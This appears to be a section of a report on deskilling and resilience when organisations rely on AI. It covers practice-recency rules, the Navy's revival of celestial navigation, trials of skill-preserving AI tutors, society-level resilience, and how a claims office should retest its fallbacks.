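Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, and anyone who falls short needs 40 supervised hours before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan describe these rules and cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual skill better than total experience did. The map's record of when each person last did a task is therefore a better guide to their skill than their years in the job.

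An office can work out how long people can go without practice from how fast their results fall:

months between practice = ln(lowest acceptable score ÷ score after practice) ÷ ln(1 − share lost each month).

The assessors get 79% of estimates right without the tool. If the office will accept 72% and the assessors lose 2% of their skill a month, they can go four and a half months without practice. If they lose 4% a month, they can go a little over two months. This assumes that each round of practice fully restores the assessors' skill, which the office can check by testing them before and after.

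The office won't know the monthly loss at first, and 80 test claims a quarter are too few to detect a small loss. It would be safer to start with one day a fortnight and cut back only if a year's results hold up.

### How the US Navy brought back the stars

The US Navy took years to restore training in celestial navigation. According to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, the Navy stopped training its fleet in 2006 and resumed lessons for navigators and their assistants in 2011. The Naval Academy also dropped the subject in 2006 and brought it back in 2015. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, describes the new lessons as three hours of basic principles within a longer navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. One student told HeraldNet that learning to use a sextant at sea could fill a year of classes.

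The Navy added more training after two fatal collisions in 2017 involving the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Bolsters Navigation Training for Quartermasters* reports that the Navy added 40 hours of celestial navigation to the course for enlisted navigation specialists. By 2026, according to the US Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the Navy had lengthened its course for ships' navigators from five weeks to seven. Ships crossing the open ocean also had to practise celestial navigation on the way.

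The Navy says that the longer course raised pass rates among enlisted sailors by 17%. Pass rates don't measure how accurately sailors can find a ship's position, and more teaching time may simply make a course easier to pass. An instructor also says that crews boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS. That is more useful to an assessor, but nobody has published figures on how far off course the crews were.

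A fallback can be useful without matching what it replaces. HeraldNet reports that even a skilled celestial navigator may be off by several miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within yards. An error of several miles is acceptable in mid-ocean but not in a harbour. An office should likewise decide how good its fallback has to be.

The training also helps with silent failures. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef near the Philippines, partly because a digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. The crew had relied entirely on GPS positions and ignored the lighthouses. Students on the navigators' course now learn the older methods before the electronic ones, so they can notice when a display looks wrong.

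### AI designed to preserve skill

An organisation can also change the AI so that people keep doing some of the thinking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students practising maths. Students with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse.

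Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ways of protecting skill without restricting the AI. They randomly divided 704 people into five groups to practise fractions. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave full answers only on request. The first of these four saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The second earned ten points for a correct answer with little or no help, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer. The third got both the feedback and the points, and the fourth got neither. Everyone then took a test without AI.

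| Effect on the odds of | Feedback (95% interval) | Points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a full answer | 0.47 (0.22 to 1.00) | 0.66 (0.31 to 1.40) |
| Solving a test problem unaided | 1.51 (0.98 to 2.33) | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.18) |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half. The points had no clear effect on either. The feedback result is promising but fragile, because the improvement in unaided scores would narrowly miss significance with a two-sided test. The researchers had predicted the direction of the result and used a one-sided test.

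The ordinary assistant also did little damage. People who had it solved 62% of the test problems and those without AI solved 65%, a difference that could be chance. Maier and colleagues think the gap may be small because people had to ask for a full answer, and fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary assistant ever did. People who received feedback did about as well as those who never had AI. The trial shows what might help learners, but it didn't test whether experts keep a skill over several years.

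An employer can also do this without changing the software. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces where people must handle some cases without AI before they get access to it, and report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

### Resilience for a whole society

Most of this evidence concerns single organisations, and there is less about whole countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides resilience measures into four kinds, which help a society resist a shock, keep vital functions going during it, recover afterwards, and adapt so that the next one does less harm. It describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not.

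Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on harm that AI causes or helps people cause, not on the loss of AI. The closest measure they list is keeping people involved so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails. They found little evidence about how well most measures work for AI, so a government can't look up how much a reserve of trained people would reduce its losses.

As with satellite timing, organisations may invest too little in resilience because much of the benefit goes to others. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience funding as small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, has awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

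Jackson (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can also give a country an advantage over its rivals. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's long-run advantage depends on the benefit left after their costs. A country that gets advanced AI later could overtake the leader if accidents cost it less, and in his illustration 5% less is enough.

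That depends a lot on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the second country starts two years late. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year and the second country 85.5, the leader keeps 10 a year and the second country keeps 14.5. The second country then catches up a little over six years after the leader started. If accidents cost them only 20 and 19, they keep 80 and 81, and the second country catches up only after 162 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if accidents use up most of the benefits of AI, but it weakens as their cost falls. It also requires resilience to cost less than it saves.

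His practical advice doesn't depend on that race. He wants firms to include AI failures in their continuity plans, and power, water and communications companies to keep manual or older ways of running their systems, even though these cost money to maintain. He warns that if a company redesigns a system so it can't run at all without AI, recovery will be extremely difficult.

### Test again

After putting the remedies in place, the office should repeat its original tests. The withdrawal should last as long as before and cover the same mix of claims, at a time staff can't predict. Only fallbacks that would survive the failure being tested should stay on. The skill test needs new claims of similar difficulty. The planted errors should be as large as before but of a different kind, because staff who remember the underpriced ceilings will check ceilings closely.

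Suppose the claims office has trained two more assessors and installed a local model to read forms. In its second test week it settles 190 claims, compared with 150 in the first. Allowing for chance, the true improvement could be anywhere from 2% to 57%. At the new rate, the office would still fall 60 claims behind each week and reach its impact tolerance, a backlog of 150 claims, after two and a half weeks instead of one and a half. The exposure has fallen far enough if the office can install a replacement AI in two weeks, but not if it needs a month.

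The repeat test needs the same precautions as the first. An office will look safer than it is if managers announce the drill, end it after a day, or hold it when the best people happen to be on duty. At least one drill should therefore take place with the strongest assessor away, and if the office can't include everyone, it should choose the other participants at random.

Anyone who has to judge a finished assessment can check that it includes:

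1. the failure it covers, with its length and how many providers and organisations it affects
2. the pre-AI baseline, and whether it belongs to the organisation or to individuals
3. the results of tests without the AI, with their dates and the names of any tasks or people left out
4. the lost gain and the fall below baseline as separate figures, each with a range
5. a separate estimate for silent failure, based on how many planted errors people caught
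6. the limits, and evidence that somebody set them before the tests
7. the date on which somebody last used each fallback for real work.

If an assessment lists a fallback without such a date, the fallback should count as missing until somebody has tried it. The office should test the fallback again whenever the supplier changes the model, an assessor leaves or AI takes over another step, and otherwise once a year.
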